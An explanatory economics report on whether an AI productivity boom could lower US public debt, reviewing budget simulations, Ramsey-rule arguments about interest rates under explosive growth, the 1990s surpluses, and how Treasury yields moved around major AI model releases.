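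Kogan and Bernstein's report for the Center for American Progress also gives results for other growth rates. With productivity growth of 3.2 percent, the debt ratio is falling by the end of the projection. When the Yale economists account for job losses and the resulting spending, debt stabilises only at the 3.2 percent rate.

In Dynan and colleagues' third scenario, about 3 million people are out of work at any time because of AI, but the debt ratio is the same as in their second scenario. This is because they assume that other workers make up the lost output, and they don't estimate the extra spending on benefits. They say that debt would fall less if other workers didn't make up the output.

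Congress might also spend far more than either of Yale's levels of support. Dynan and colleagues calculate that a universal basic income of $15,000 per person per year would cost more than $5 trillion annually, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest.

### Longer lives, defence and interest

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, adds effects that the other models mostly leave out. It first simulates a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity that benefits the whole economy, like earlier booms. By 2036, this rise cuts the deficit to about 2 percent of GDP and moves the primary balance into surplus. The 2036 deficit alone shrinks by almost 5 percent of GDP, or $2.2 trillion.

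They then add five side effects of an AI boom. Bove's article gives these sizes for them:

| Side effect | Size |
|---|---|
| Longer lives | 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036 |
| Income moving from wages to capital | A lower average tax rate |
| Fewer people working, more needing support | A 3% drop in labour force participation, or about 6 million people |
| Higher interest rates | About $60 billion in extra interest costs by 2036 |
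| An AI arms race | More than $350 billion in extra defence spending over ten years |

Together, these offset half to two thirds of the improvement, according to Pringle (2026), in *Elon Musk says AI is the only way*. The 2036 deficit would still be roughly $0.7 trillion to $1.1 trillion smaller.

Most of the loss seems to come from lower tax revenue. Three million extra retirees at about $42,000 each would cost some $130 billion a year, the extra defence spending averages $35 billion a year, and interest adds $60 billion. These total about $225 billion, but the side effects must cost at least $1.1 trillion. Even if the government spent as much on each of the 6 million people who left the labour force as it does on a retiree, that would add only about $250 billion. The remaining $600 billion or more is probably revenue lost because capital is taxed more lightly and fewer people work.

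The $60 billion interest cost looks low. If it is an annual figure and the debt is around $50 trillion by then, it implies a rise of only about 0.1 percentage points in the average interest rate. But the simulation of an ordinary productivity boom already includes some increase in interest rates, so the $60 billion may be only the additional effect of AI investment.

AI could raise or lower health spending. It might make hospitals more efficient and cut administrative work, which accounts for about a quarter of health costs. It might also help people live longer and lead them to use more care. In an earlier simulation, *The Fiscal Frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2025) found that AI's effects on mortality and on the price and use of health care could lower the annual deficit by 0.82 percent of GDP by 2044 or raise it by 1.63 percent of GDP.

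*Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?*, a 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, describes a model in which faster growth makes the deficit worse. Productivity growth rises from 1.8 to 2.7 percent everywhere except in health care, which doesn't become more efficient. Wages rise across the economy, so care becomes more expensive, and people want more of it as they get richer. Health spending reaches 21.7 percent of GDP in 2035 instead of 21 percent, and the government pays about half. The real interest rate on government debt rises by half a percentage point more than it otherwise would. The deficit reaches 7.9 percent of GDP instead of 7.2 percent.

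The two costs are large enough to produce that result. Half of the extra health spending is about 0.35 percent of GDP, and half a percentage point of interest on a debt at least as large as GDP is 0.5 percent of GDP or more. But the result depends on assuming that AI does nothing for health care productivity for a decade while transforming the rest of the economy. It also requires interest costs to rise quickly, although the government would refinance its long-term bonds only gradually.

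### Why the results differ

Two other estimates are more modest. Third Way combines productivity estimates from the Penn Wharton Budget Model with CBO's rules of thumb and finds that AI would raise GDP by 1.9 percent and lower federal debt by $435 billion by 2035. The higher GDP and lower debt together would reduce the debt ratio by only about 3 percentage points. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, finds that AI could lower their public debt by about 10 percent of GDP by the mid-2030s if employment also grows. Debt would still rise from around 110 percent of GDP to roughly 150 percent, according to Modern Diplomacy's *AI Boom Won't Magically Fix the Debt Problem Facing Major Economies* (2026).

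In the table, results are debt as a share of GDP unless the row says otherwise.

| Model and scenario | Growth assumption | Year | Without the boost | With the boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale (May), no mass job loss | Productivity growth of 2.5% | 2035 | 118% | 100.3% |
| Yale (May), job loss and low support | Same | 2035 | 118% | 108% |
| Yale (May), job loss and high support | Same | 2035 | 118% | 112% |
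| Center for American Progress, using Yale's model | Same | Mid-2030s | – | Levels off near 105% |
| Yale (July), revenue | GDP growth of 3.3% | 2030 | – | Up to $216 billion higher |
| Harris and colleagues, broad boom, deficit | Once-in-a-generation rise | 2036 | – | Lower by about 5% of GDP |
| Harris and colleagues, with side effects, deficit | Same | 2036 | – | Lower by about 1.7–2.5% of GDP |
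| Third Way | GDP 1.9% higher by 2035 | 2035 | – | About 3 points lower |
| Washington Examiner, deficit | Productivity growth of 2.7%, not 1.8% | 2035 | 7.2% | 7.9% |
| OECD countries | Higher productivity and employment | Mid-2030s | About 160% | About 150% |
| CBO (2025) | +0.5 points a year | 2055 | 156% | 113% |
| Dynan and colleagues, shared gains | +0.5 points a year | 2056 | 175% | 136% |
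| Dynan and colleagues, gains to the richest fifth | +0.5 points a year | 2056 | 175% | 126% |
| Dynan and colleagues, gains to capital only | +1 point a year | 2056 | 175% | 126% |
| Bales, constant interest rate | +0.2 points a year | 2056 | 185% | 161% |
| Bales, constant interest rate | +0.4 points a year | 2056 | 185% | 139% |
| Bales, falling interest rate | +0.4 points a year | 2056 | 185% | 113% |

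Much of the variation comes from the size of the boost and how many years it has to build up. The long-run models agree more closely when compared for a boost of the same size. Each extra tenth of a percentage point of annual growth lowers the 2056 debt ratio by about 8 points in Dynan and colleagues' first scenario and by about 12 in Bales's. If Dynan and colleagues had also held interest rates constant, their figure would be about 10.

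The results over ten years depend more on what happens to workers and who receives the new income. Yale's May scenarios differ by 12 points of GDP even though productivity grows equally fast in all of them. Side effects offset at least half of the improvement that Harris and colleagues find, though they still conclude that the growth rate matters more than any other variable in their model.

### What the models can't show

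None of these models covers explosive growth. The largest boost Dynan and colleagues consider is one percentage point a year, and they estimate its effect by doubling the effect of a half-point boost as a starting point. CBO's public budget tool doesn't accept productivity changes larger than half a point, so Kogan and Bernstein extrapolated to test faster growth. Extrapolating is reasonable for an extra point or so, but not for growth of 20 percent a year. At that rate, if wages kept up with GDP, a retiree's Social Security benefit would fall by half relative to wages in under four years, and Congress would surely change the law.

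Even with moderate growth, much of the projected improvement depends on the assumption that policy stays the same. If Congress let non-interest spending grow in line with the larger economy, Dynan and colleagues' 39-point improvement would shrink to about 9 points. They think something like this could well happen. Defence spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for three decades, and other discretionary spending and revenue have shown none for six. Voters might not accept schools, roads and veterans' hospitals falling behind private spending during a boom.

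The models also use different simple rules for how productivity growth affects interest rates. CBO raises rates by about as much as it raises productivity growth, while Bales's main simulation leaves them unchanged. In a second version, he lowers the interest rate by 0.3 points for every 0.1 points of extra productivity growth, on the theory that investors would accept lower yields if government finances were healthier and inflation were lower. With a 0.4-point boost to productivity growth, the rate falls from 4.3 to 3.1 percent and debt reaches only 113 percent of GDP in 2056. Bales calls this the upper bound of AI's possible effect on interest rates and acknowledges that standard growth theory predicts the opposite.

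Another weakness is that Bales assumes the gains start at once and last for 30 years. Companies often need years to reorganise their work around a new technology, and he notes that a delay until 2030 would noticeably reduce the effect on debt. If the boost is temporary, the debt ratio will start climbing again once it ends.

### What tax changes would do

The surpluses after World War II depended on Truman's success in delaying tax cuts and on an income tax that Congress had extended to most workers during the war. The tax was effective at raising revenue from wages, which were the largest part of national income. In an AI boom, wages might grow less than any other part of income.

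In Dynan and colleagues' fourth scenario, if the government collected 25.9 percent of the new capital income instead of 15 percent, debt in 2056 would be lower by about 45 percentage points of GDP. No other policy choice in these models makes such a large difference. The actual reduction would be smaller, because a higher tax on capital would discourage saving and investment, and some capital would move abroad unless other countries raised their taxes too.

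Congress could collect some of the needed revenue through existing taxes. It could raise the corporate rate and the top income tax rate, or end the rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains that built up before the owner died. A tax on consumption would also reach people who live on capital income, but only when they spend it. Rich households save a large share of their income, so much of the revenue might arrive after years of further government borrowing. A special tax on AI companies would require a legal definition of one, which would be hard to write when most businesses use AI.

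The government could also own shares in businesses through a public investment fund. Companies work hard to reduce their taxes but have no reason to hide profits from their shareholders, so a public stake might bring in more than a tax at a similar rate. But if the government borrowed to buy the shares, its debt would rise immediately, and it would gain only if the shares earned more than the interest on that debt.

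Some proposals would reduce revenue. Abolishing payroll taxes would make workers about 15 percent cheaper to employ, which might slow their replacement by AI, but those taxes pay for much of Social Security and Medicare. Elmendorf told The Center Square, a news service, that he had seen no sign of Congress dealing with AI's effects on taxes and spending.

Congress may be more tempted to cut taxes if a boom brings in extra money. Bales points out that tax cuts helped eliminate the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years. His results are especially sensitive to tax cuts because he expects revenue to grow much faster than GDP. If Congress cut taxes enough to keep revenue at a constant share of GDP, his 0.4-point boost would lower the 2056 debt ratio by roughly 28 points instead of 46.

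## Would explosive growth raise interest rates?

Explosive growth would probably raise real interest rates, possibly by more than growth itself rises. CBO's rule that the two rise by about the same amount is one case of a more general theory, in which the effect on rates depends on how willing people are to save when they expect to be rich. In a few economists' models, rates fall instead, often because the people who buy government bonds gain little from the boom.

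### Why people who expect to be richer save less

Most people prefer fairly steady spending to a lean year followed by a lavish one, so they borrow and save to even it out. Economists call this consumption smoothing. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now and some reason to borrow. But people can't all borrow at once, because every loan needs a lender. If everyone expects to be richer, the interest rate rises until enough of them agree to lend.

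The standard formula, known as the Ramsey rule, is:

r = ρ + θ × g

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth of consumption per person. Rho (ρ) measures impatience, the return people would want for waiting a year even if their consumption stayed the same. Theta (θ) measures how much they dislike uneven consumption, or how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they get richer. If θ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves what an extra dollar is worth to them. If θ is 2, doubling it cuts the dollar's value to a quarter, and if θ is 0.5, to about 70 percent.

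Suppose θ is 1, ρ is 1 percent and consumption grows by 10 percent a year. Someone who lends a dollar for a year will be 10 percent richer when it is repaid, so each dollar will matter less to them. They need $1.10 to make up for that, plus about another cent for the wait, so the interest rate has to be about 11 percent.

For public debt, the interest-growth gap matters more than the interest rate itself. If population is constant and consumption grows as fast as GDP, subtracting g from both sides gives:

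r − g = ρ + (θ − 1) × g

When θ is 1, the gap equals ρ, however fast the economy grows. Faster growth widens the gap if θ is above 1 and narrows it if θ is below 1. The table shows the effect of raising growth from 2 to 10 percent, with ρ at 1 percent. The last column gives the primary balance that would then keep debt steady at 100 percent of GDP.

| θ | Real interest rate | Gap (r − g) | Primary balance needed at 10% growth |
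|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rises from 2% to 6% | Falls from 0 to −4 points | Deficit of 3.6% of GDP |
| 1 | Rises from 3% to 11% | Stays at 1 point | Surplus of 0.9% of GDP |
| 2 | Rises from 5% to 21% | Widens from 3 to 11 points | Surplus of 10% of GDP |

If θ is 0.5, the debt ratio would fall even if the government kept running the fiscal 2026 primary deficit of 2.9 percent of GDP. If θ is 2, the government would need a very large surplus just to hold the ratio steady, even though the economy would be growing five times as fast as before.

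Economists don't agree on θ. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) writes the formula with the inverse of θ, which researchers usually set between 0.2 and 2. That puts θ between 0.5 and 5, and at 5, growth of 10 percent would mean an interest rate of 51 percent. The favourable case in the table, a gap of minus four points, has to describe a boom that eventually slows. If incomes grew faster than the interest rate forever, the present value of future income would be infinite and people could borrow unlimited amounts against it.

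The simple formula also leaves out risk, which is one reason governments can often borrow at less than the growth rate. People who are unsure of their future income want savings that will still be there if things go badly, so they accept a lower return on safe bonds. Chow and colleagues' version for uncertain growth subtracts a term for this:

r = ρ + θ × g − ½ × θ² × (variance of growth)

With θ at 2, one extra percentage point of expected growth raises the interest rate by two points. But if AI also makes growth much harder to predict, raising its standard deviation from 2 percentage points to 10, the extra caution lowers the rate by 1.9 points, cancelling almost all of the increase.

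### Rapid growth and extinction

Chow and colleagues apply this theory to two kinds of transformative AI. They define aligned AI as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year, and unaligned AI as technology that causes human extinction. Expecting either one raises real interest rates, because people save less when they think they will soon be much richer or dead. With θ at 1 and ρ at 1 percent, growth of 30 percent a year would bring an interest rate of 31 percent.

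In the formula, a risk of extinction has the same effect as greater impatience. If people think there is a 1 percent chance each year that nobody will be alive to collect, lenders want about one more percentage point of interest. The risk doesn't raise growth, so the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate widens by the whole point. A government whose lenders fear extinction from AI is therefore worse off than one whose lenders expect a boom, unless θ is well above 1.

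Chow and colleagues also find that faster growth raises interest rates in models with one typical household, models where people can't insure themselves against losing income, and models with both workers and retirees. Uninsured risk lowers the interest rate overall, but in the benchmark version an extra percentage point of growth still raises it by θ percentage points. They stress that the link holds only over long periods. Over a year or two, a central bank can set rates too high for the state of the economy, so that high rates coincide with slow growth.

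The interest rate would be 31 percent if people were sure that explosive growth was coming. If they are unsure, the yield on a bond sold beforehand depends on how likely they think it is. Suppose investors see a 20 percent chance that AI will make everyone ten times richer in 30 years than they would otherwise be. With θ at 1, a dollar paid in 30 years is worth only a tenth as much to them if that happens, but keeps its full value otherwise. On average the dollar loses 18 percent of its value, so a 30-year bond has to yield only about 0.66 percentage points more.

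A bigger boom hardly changes this. Even if everyone became infinitely rich, the bond would yield only 0.74 percentage points more, the same increase as from a 20 percent chance of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, make the related point that a bond payment is worth nothing to investors after a catastrophe or in a world where everyone already has all they want. So if investors think explosive growth is possible but unlikely, long-term rates can be only slightly higher than usual when that growth starts.

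### The demand for investment

If AI makes new machines very productive, companies will also want to borrow to build them, competing with the government for savings. In a newspaper column, Cowen expects this to push up real interest rates for several decades. He expects heavy spending on chips, data centres and power plants, and later on projects that AI makes worthwhile, such as desalination plants that open dry regions to building. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, would be like billions of workers joining the world economy at once, and he thinks it could raise investment by 5 percent of US GDP or more. Savings would not keep up at first, partly because ageing societies are spending what they have saved. Later, AI would create enough new wealth to bring rates down again. He calls all this "more a guess than a prediction".

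*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes the extreme case, in which machines can do all work, including building more machines. The interest rate then has to equal the return on capital, which is the number of new machines one machine can build in a year. If that number is 0.3, anyone with money can earn 30 percent a year by investing in machines and has little reason to lend to a government for much less.

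Even when technology alone sets the interest rate, θ determines how much people save at that rate, and therefore how fast the economy grows. Rearranging the Ramsey rule gives g = (r − ρ) / θ. With an interest rate of 30 percent and ρ at 1 percent, consumption grows by 29 percent a year if θ is 1, but only by 14.5 percent if θ is 2. The interest rate therefore exceeds the growth rate by one point in the first economy and 15.5 points in the second. Governments in the second economy would face a very large interest bill because people chose to consume much of the new wealth immediately.

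High investment demand may also take time to appear. Andrews and Farboodi mention research on investments that are hard to reverse, where good news about future productivity can make companies wait for better information. Waiting would temporarily lower the demand for loans, and so lower interest rates. Much like Cowen, Caballero (2026) finds in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* that rates rise and then fall. Optimism about AI raises investment and real rates during the boom, but if it lasts long enough, the economy settles with more capital, higher wages and a lower interest rate.

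### Who receives the gains

The Ramsey rule assumes that everyone shares in growth. But the interest rate depends on how much the people who buy and sell bonds expect to consume, and AI might make them richer or poorer than average. Caleb Maresca has written two papers on this, with nearly opposite results.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models a future in which AI replaces all human labour and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of control is proportional to its wealth when the technology arrives, raised to the power λ. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share. If λ is 1, a household with twice the wealth gets twice the share, and if λ is 4, it gets sixteen times as much. Once the technology arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year.

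He calculates interest rates at the moment people start to expect this, using two forecasts of when such AI might arrive, one from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting site Metaculus.

| How control of AI depends on wealth | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (λ = 0) | 3.1% | 5.7–7.2% |
| In proportion (λ = 1) | 9.9–16.3% | 12.2–12.5% |
| Much more than in proportion (λ = 4) | 10.9–18.5% | 13.3–15.4% |

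Rates rise even with λ at 0 because people expect to be richer, as in Chow and colleagues' theory. Most of the further increase comes from households competing to own capital before AI arrives. They save about 80 percent of output at first, but because they all do it, none gains an advantage over the others and all consume less. Maresca admits that this savings rate is extreme.

Interest rates rise in the model despite all the saving because only capital counts in the race. Someone who buys a bond falls behind, so bonds have to pay enough extra to make up for it, even as the saving drives down the return on capital itself. If government bonds also counted as wealth in the race, they would need no extra yield, and their return would match the falling return on capital. The model illustrates well how rates could jump before any growth arrives, but its figures are a poor guide to what a government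 would pay.

In 2026 Maresca, a PhD student at New York University, published a paper in which AI lowers interest rates. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very quickly.

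According to Andrews and Farboodi, AI moves wealth toward people who own shares and other risky assets. The people whose saving determines the safe rate own few of these assets, and AI may make their work less valuable, so they expect to consume less in future even though the economy is booming. This makes g in the Ramsey rule negative for them. If they expect their consumption to fall by 1 percent a year, and θ is 1 and ρ is 1 percent, the safe rate is zero.

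With growth of 11 percent, a real interest rate of zero and a primary balance of zero, the debt ratio would halve in less than seven years. But the primary balance might not stay at zero. The interest rate would be low because many workers were getting poorer, and those workers would pay less tax and probably need more government help. The low rate also depends on shareholders not borrowing at close to zero to buy shares that return more than 20 percent. Unless the risk of the shares or limits on borrowing stopped them, they would do this until the safe rate rose.

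Interest rates could fall even if ordinary households did well. Rich people save a larger share of their income than others do, so if most of the gains from AI go to them, total saving rises. Caballero builds this into his model, which is why rates eventually fall in it. The extra savings also help pay for more investment in AI.

### Safer bonds and better goods

Faster growth could make government bonds safer. Howard Kung, James Paron and Hanno Lustig argue in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that Treasury investors are in effect betting on growth, because growth improves the budget. They assume that real interest rates rise about one for one with productivity growth, which alone would make existing bonds less valuable. But they find that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would improve future budgets enough to raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion,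 or about 4 percent. If investors fully believed this would happen, yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points.

This can't go on for long as growth gets faster. A bond never pays more than it promises, so better public finances can lower its yield only by removing the extra yield investors now demand for the risk of default or inflation. Kung, Paron and Lustig estimate that an extra half a percentage point of growth would raise the value of the debt by $6.5 trillion. For a gain that large, yields would have to fall by about 3.5 percentage points, which is likely far more than investors now demand for those risks.

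Explosive growth might also limit the rise in interest rates by giving people better things to save for. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog that Cowen co-writes, presents this argument by Nicholas Decker. Growth brings better and entirely new products, such as television, as well as more of the old ones. If a dollar will buy something far better in 20 years, people may want to save more, even if they expect to be rich by then. For example, if people expected AI to cure ageing, they would have a strong reason to save for the cure.

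Chow and colleagues accept that this is possible. They cite work by Philip Trammell showing that a steady supply of new goods can keep an extra dollar valuable forever, in which case growth would not raise interest rates, though fear of extinction still would. This is like setting θ to zero. With ρ at 1 percent, growth of 10 percent would leave the interest rate at 1 percent and the gap at minus 9 percentage points. Chow and colleagues find the same result if people care only about how much they consume compared with others, because a boom that raises everyone's consumption equally would then make nobody feel richer.

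A reply in the online discussion *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* gives the best reason to think the effect is only partial. New goods have slowed the fall in the value of an extra dollar but have not stopped it. The writer expects the same in an AI boom and thinks most investors would too. That suggests θ is above zero but lower than a simple count of goods would imply.

### Estimates for smaller booms

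Two recent studies estimate the effect of faster growth with detailed models of saving and investment. In *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand* (Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues, 2025), the interest rate adjusts to balance the supply of assets with the demand for them. Asset supply consists of government debt, productive capital and the value of companies' future profits. Asset demand is the wealth that households and foreign investors want to hold. If supply grows faster than demand, issuers have to offer a higher return.

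In the United States, demand for assets increased by 390 percent of GDP after 1950, compared with 30 percent for supply, and the average real return fell by about two percentage points to 4.2 percent in 2024. Ageing, inequality, foreign buyers and slower productivity growth added to demand.

AI could reverse part of this. It would raise the supply of assets through higher profits and new data centres. Faster growth would also lower demand for them relative to GDP, because it makes young workers, who own little, richer compared with retirees, who own a lot. Silicon Continent, a newsletter on the European economy, uses Auclert and colleagues' results to estimate the growth effect. The productivity slowdown since the 1950s lowered interest rates by 1.18 percentage points, so an AI boom that undid it would raise them by the same amount.

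Auclert and colleagues conclude that faster productivity growth would still help the budget. Interest rates would rise by less than the growth rate, so debt would cost less to carry, and old-age benefits would shrink relative to GDP. Higher profits alone would instead add to the supply of assets and push up interest rates without raising growth, leaving less room for government debt.

Auclert and colleagues estimate that population ageing will add another 220 percent of GDP to asset demand by 2100, enough for government debt to reach 250 percent of GDP without higher interest rates. If investors accept lower yields on Treasuries only while Treasuries are fairly scarce, the limit is closer to 180 percent. But spending on pensions and health care would push the debt past either level, and Auclert and colleagues find that stabilising it at any level would require permanent tax increases or spending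 cuts of at least 10 percent of GDP.

Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r*?*, puts the neutral rate for advanced economies as a group at about 0.6 percent after inflation in 2025, with a plausible range of zero to 1.2 percent. An AI-driven growth boom would raise it by about one percentage point over several years. A lasting fear of inflation would raise it by about as much, but much faster. Rates would return to their levels before the 2008 financial crisis only if several such changes happened together.

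Rachel does not model inequality, which other researchers think may have lowered the neutral rate by about one percentage point over the past 30 years. That is as large as the entire effect he estimates for AI. Silicon Continent treats inequality as a minor influence on interest rates in an AI boom, but if most of the gains went to people who save most of their income, their saving could cancel much of the increase in rates.

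Bessent, Warsh and Stephen Miran, whom Trump appointed to the Federal Reserve Board, have argued that the coming AI boom justifies lower interest rates because higher productivity will reduce costs and therefore inflation. Krugman, in *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates*, agrees that AI could reduce costs but rejects the conclusion. If Rachel is right about the neutral rate, the Federal Reserve would eventually have to raise its own rate by about a point to avoid overheating the economy. Cutting it instead would help the Treasury for a while but risk higher inflation.

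These studies are the best guide to a boom that adds about a percentage point to growth, but multiplying their results by ten would not give a reliable estimate for explosive growth. Rachel finds that savers and companies become more or less sensitive to interest rates as the economy changes, so their past sensitivity is a poor guide to the effect of a large shock.

### Higher rates without the growth

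Investors can move money between countries, so a boom in one country raises interest rates in others. Silicon Continent warns that Europe could import higher rates from an American AI boom without getting much of the growth. European companies were slow to adopt information technology in earlier decades, partly because strict job protection made it expensive to reorganise work, and the same could happen with AI.

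Higher interest rates cost a government more when it owes more. France's debt is 113 percent of GDP and Italy's is 135 percent. According to Silicon Continent, each percentage point increase in interest rates would require permanent tax increases or spending cuts of about 1 percent of GDP in France and 1.3 percent in Italy. If rates rose by the full 1.18 points, the required tax increases or spending cuts would be about 1.3 percent of GDP in France and 1.6 percent in Italy.

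Explosive growth abroad would be far more dangerous. In the earlier example with θ at 1, growth of 10 percent raises the real interest rate from 3 to 11 percent. If France paid those eight extra points on all its debt while its own growth stayed the same, the cost would be about 9 percent of GDP a year. Britain's primary surpluses between the wars averaged 6.2 percent of GDP but barely reduced its debt.

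A country in this position would have some defences. Its savers would earn high returns on their foreign investments, and the government could tax those returns. It could also bring back the capital controls that many countries used after World War II to keep savings at home. But controls would stop its savers from investing in the boom abroad, and would probably deter foreign lenders.

The United States could have the same problem for a time if interest rates rose before growth did. Companies borrow to build data centres before the centres produce anything, and in Maresca's 2025 model, rates jump as soon as people expect transformative AI. The government would then refinance its debt at these higher rates while the economy was still growing at its usual pace.

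### When growth comes as a surprise

If growth arrives before lenders expect it, it shrinks existing debt relative to GDP, as surprise inflation does, until the government has to refinance.

Suppose debt equals GDP, the interest rate is 3 percent and the primary balance is zero. An unexpected boom then raises real growth to 10 percent. With inflation of 2 percent, nominal growth is about 12 percent. If θ is 1 and ρ is 1 percent, new lenders want 11 percent after inflation, or about 13 percent in nominal terms. As in the earlier inflation example, all the debt carries the old rate in the first year, and refinancing starts to raise the average rate in the second.

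| Debt refinanced each year | Ratio after year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 84.6 | 77.8 | 71.5 |
| A third | 92.0 | 87.3 | 85.5 | 86.3 |
| All | 92.0 | 92.8 | 93.6 | 94.4 |

With no refinancing, the debt ratio falls by more than a quarter in four years. If a third of the debt comes due each year, roughly as in the United States, the ratio falls by 14.5 points in three years and then slowly rises. It would take about 18 more years to return to 100, so the government would keep much of the gain for years.

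If θ is 2, however, new lenders want about 23 percent interest. With a third of the debt refinanced each year, the ratio is back above its starting level by the fourth year, at 103, and with all of it refinanced each year, the ratio reaches 122. If θ is 0.5, the new rate is about 8 percent, and the ratio falls to 79 with a third refinanced each year or 82 with all of it.

The example also assumes a balanced primary budget. If the primary deficit were instead 2.9 percent of GDP each year, with θ at 1 and a third of the debt refinanced annually, the ratio would be about 98 after four years instead of 86. The boom would probably shrink the deficit, but Congress would have only a few years before most of the debt carried the new rate.

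Lenders lose less from surprise growth than from surprise inflation. Inflation cuts what their money will buy, but after surprise growth they still get the purchasing power they were promised and only miss the chance to lend at the new, higher rate. Their bonds still fall in price at once. A ten-year bond that pays 3 percent would be worth only about $46 per $100 of face value once new bonds paid 13 percent. Banks and pension funds with many such bonds could be in serious trouble during a boom, and the government might have to borrow to rescue them.

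The government gains less if lenders expect the boom. If they had already raised the average interest rate on the debt to 6 percent, the first year of 12 percent growth would reduce the debt ratio by 5.4 points instead of 8.

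## What do past booms and bond markets show about growth and interest rates?

The last US technology boom lowered the debt ratio mainly by improving the budget, because returns to lenders offset most of the direct effect of growth. Across countries, real interest rates tend to be higher when forecasters expect faster growth. Yet US bond yields have fallen around the releases of new AI models. Economists disagree about why yields rose sharply in 2026.

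### The boom of the 1990s

At market prices, the US debt ratio fell from 48.2 percent at the end of 1993 to 28.5 percent at the end of 2001. Hall and Sargent's accounting divides the fall like this:

| Source of the change | Points of GDP |
|---|---|
| Primary surpluses | −15.9 |
| Real GDP growth | −12.2 |
| Real returns to bondholders | +8.4 |
| Total | −19.7 |

Growth in excess of those returns lowered the ratio by only 3.8 points, about a fifth of the total fall, and even that estimate may be too high. If savings bonds and other debt that investors can't trade earned the same return as tradable bonds, lenders' returns raised the ratio by 14.0 points, more than growth lowered it, and 5.6 points of the fall are unexplained.

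The returns don't show that the boom raised interest rates, because they include capital gains, and long-term bondholders did particularly well in these years.

Hall and Sargent don't say how much of the surpluses came from boom revenue and how much from policy decisions. If federal revenue's rise of 2.2 percent of GDP over the decade built up evenly over the eight years, it added roughly 9 of the 15.9 points. The rest would have come mostly from spending, which Congress had capped in 1990 and which fell relative to GDP as the armed forces shrank after the Cold War.

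The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Congress raised the top income tax rate from 31 to 39.6 percent in 1993, so some of the extra revenue came from that increase. On the other hand, a boom makes existing spending smaller relative to GDP without anyone voting to cut it.

The debt ratio rose again by 20.3 points between 2001 and 2009. Primary deficits alone would have raised it by 20.8 points. These deficits followed the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 and the financial crisis.

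### Expected growth and real rates across countries

One boom in one country can't show how growth generally affects interest rates. Chow and colleagues looked for the relationship in data from up to 89 countries over about 30 years.

Measuring the real interest rate was the main difficulty. Most earlier researchers took the yield on ordinary bonds and subtracted an inflation forecast based on past inflation. In September 2023, US prices were 3.7 percent higher than a year earlier, but professional forecasters expected inflation of only 2.7 percent over the next year. The older method would therefore have put the real rate one percentage point too low.

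Chow and colleagues instead used ten-year inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries. For the larger group of countries, they took ordinary ten-year yields and subtracted both professional forecasters' inflation expectations for the next ten years and an estimate of default risk, based on the price of insurance against a government default. They compared these real rates with forecasters' growth expectations for the same ten years.

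The table shows how much higher the real rate was for each extra percentage point of expected growth. The ranges cover both GDP and consumption growth.

| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds minus expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60–0.65 | 0.19 |
| Changes between surveys | 0.50–0.99 | 0.23–0.42 |
| Changes over two years | 0.41–0.44 | 0.28–0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.40–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 |

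Chow and colleagues trust the estimates based on changes, which average 0.53, more than those based on levels. This slope is θ in the Ramsey rule. A θ of about 0.5 would help a government in debt, because growth would exceed the interest rate in a boom.

The evidence for this is limited. Noise in the surveys probably pulls the estimated slope toward zero, so the true θ may be higher. Changes in expected growth explain at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. Chow and colleagues also dropped cases in which expected GDP growth moved by more than half a point between surveys, so the data come from small revisions and provide little evidence about explosive growth. The correlation also doesn't prove that expecting faster growth raises rates. The 2023 draft included plans to test causation using patent announcements, but that section was unfinished.

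Other researchers have found a weak or negative relationship between growth and interest rates, often when using short-term rates or other measures of inflation. Andrews and Farboodi report that the June 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper still finds a positive one.

At the end of 2022, the US ten-year real yield was 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues calculated that, on past patterns, this pointed to average growth of 2.6 percent over the next ten years, and that the British yield of −0.2 percent pointed to 0.7 percent. They warned against taking the exact figures seriously, but both are far below explosive growth. In an earlier essay, *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had similarly concluded from low real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

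### Bond yields when new AI models come out

If investors expect AI to speed up growth, impressive new models should push real yields up, but Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around major releases. They studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and followed Treasury yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after.

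On average, yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before a model's release, perhaps because outside testers already had it, and lasted about six weeks afterwards. Yields also fell on TIPS, the Treasury's inflation-protected bonds.

To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates, keeping the number of releases in each year the same. After they corrected for testing many kinds of bond, the probability of getting such a result by chance was about 4 percent for a window of 15 trading days on either side of each release and 13 percent for 30.

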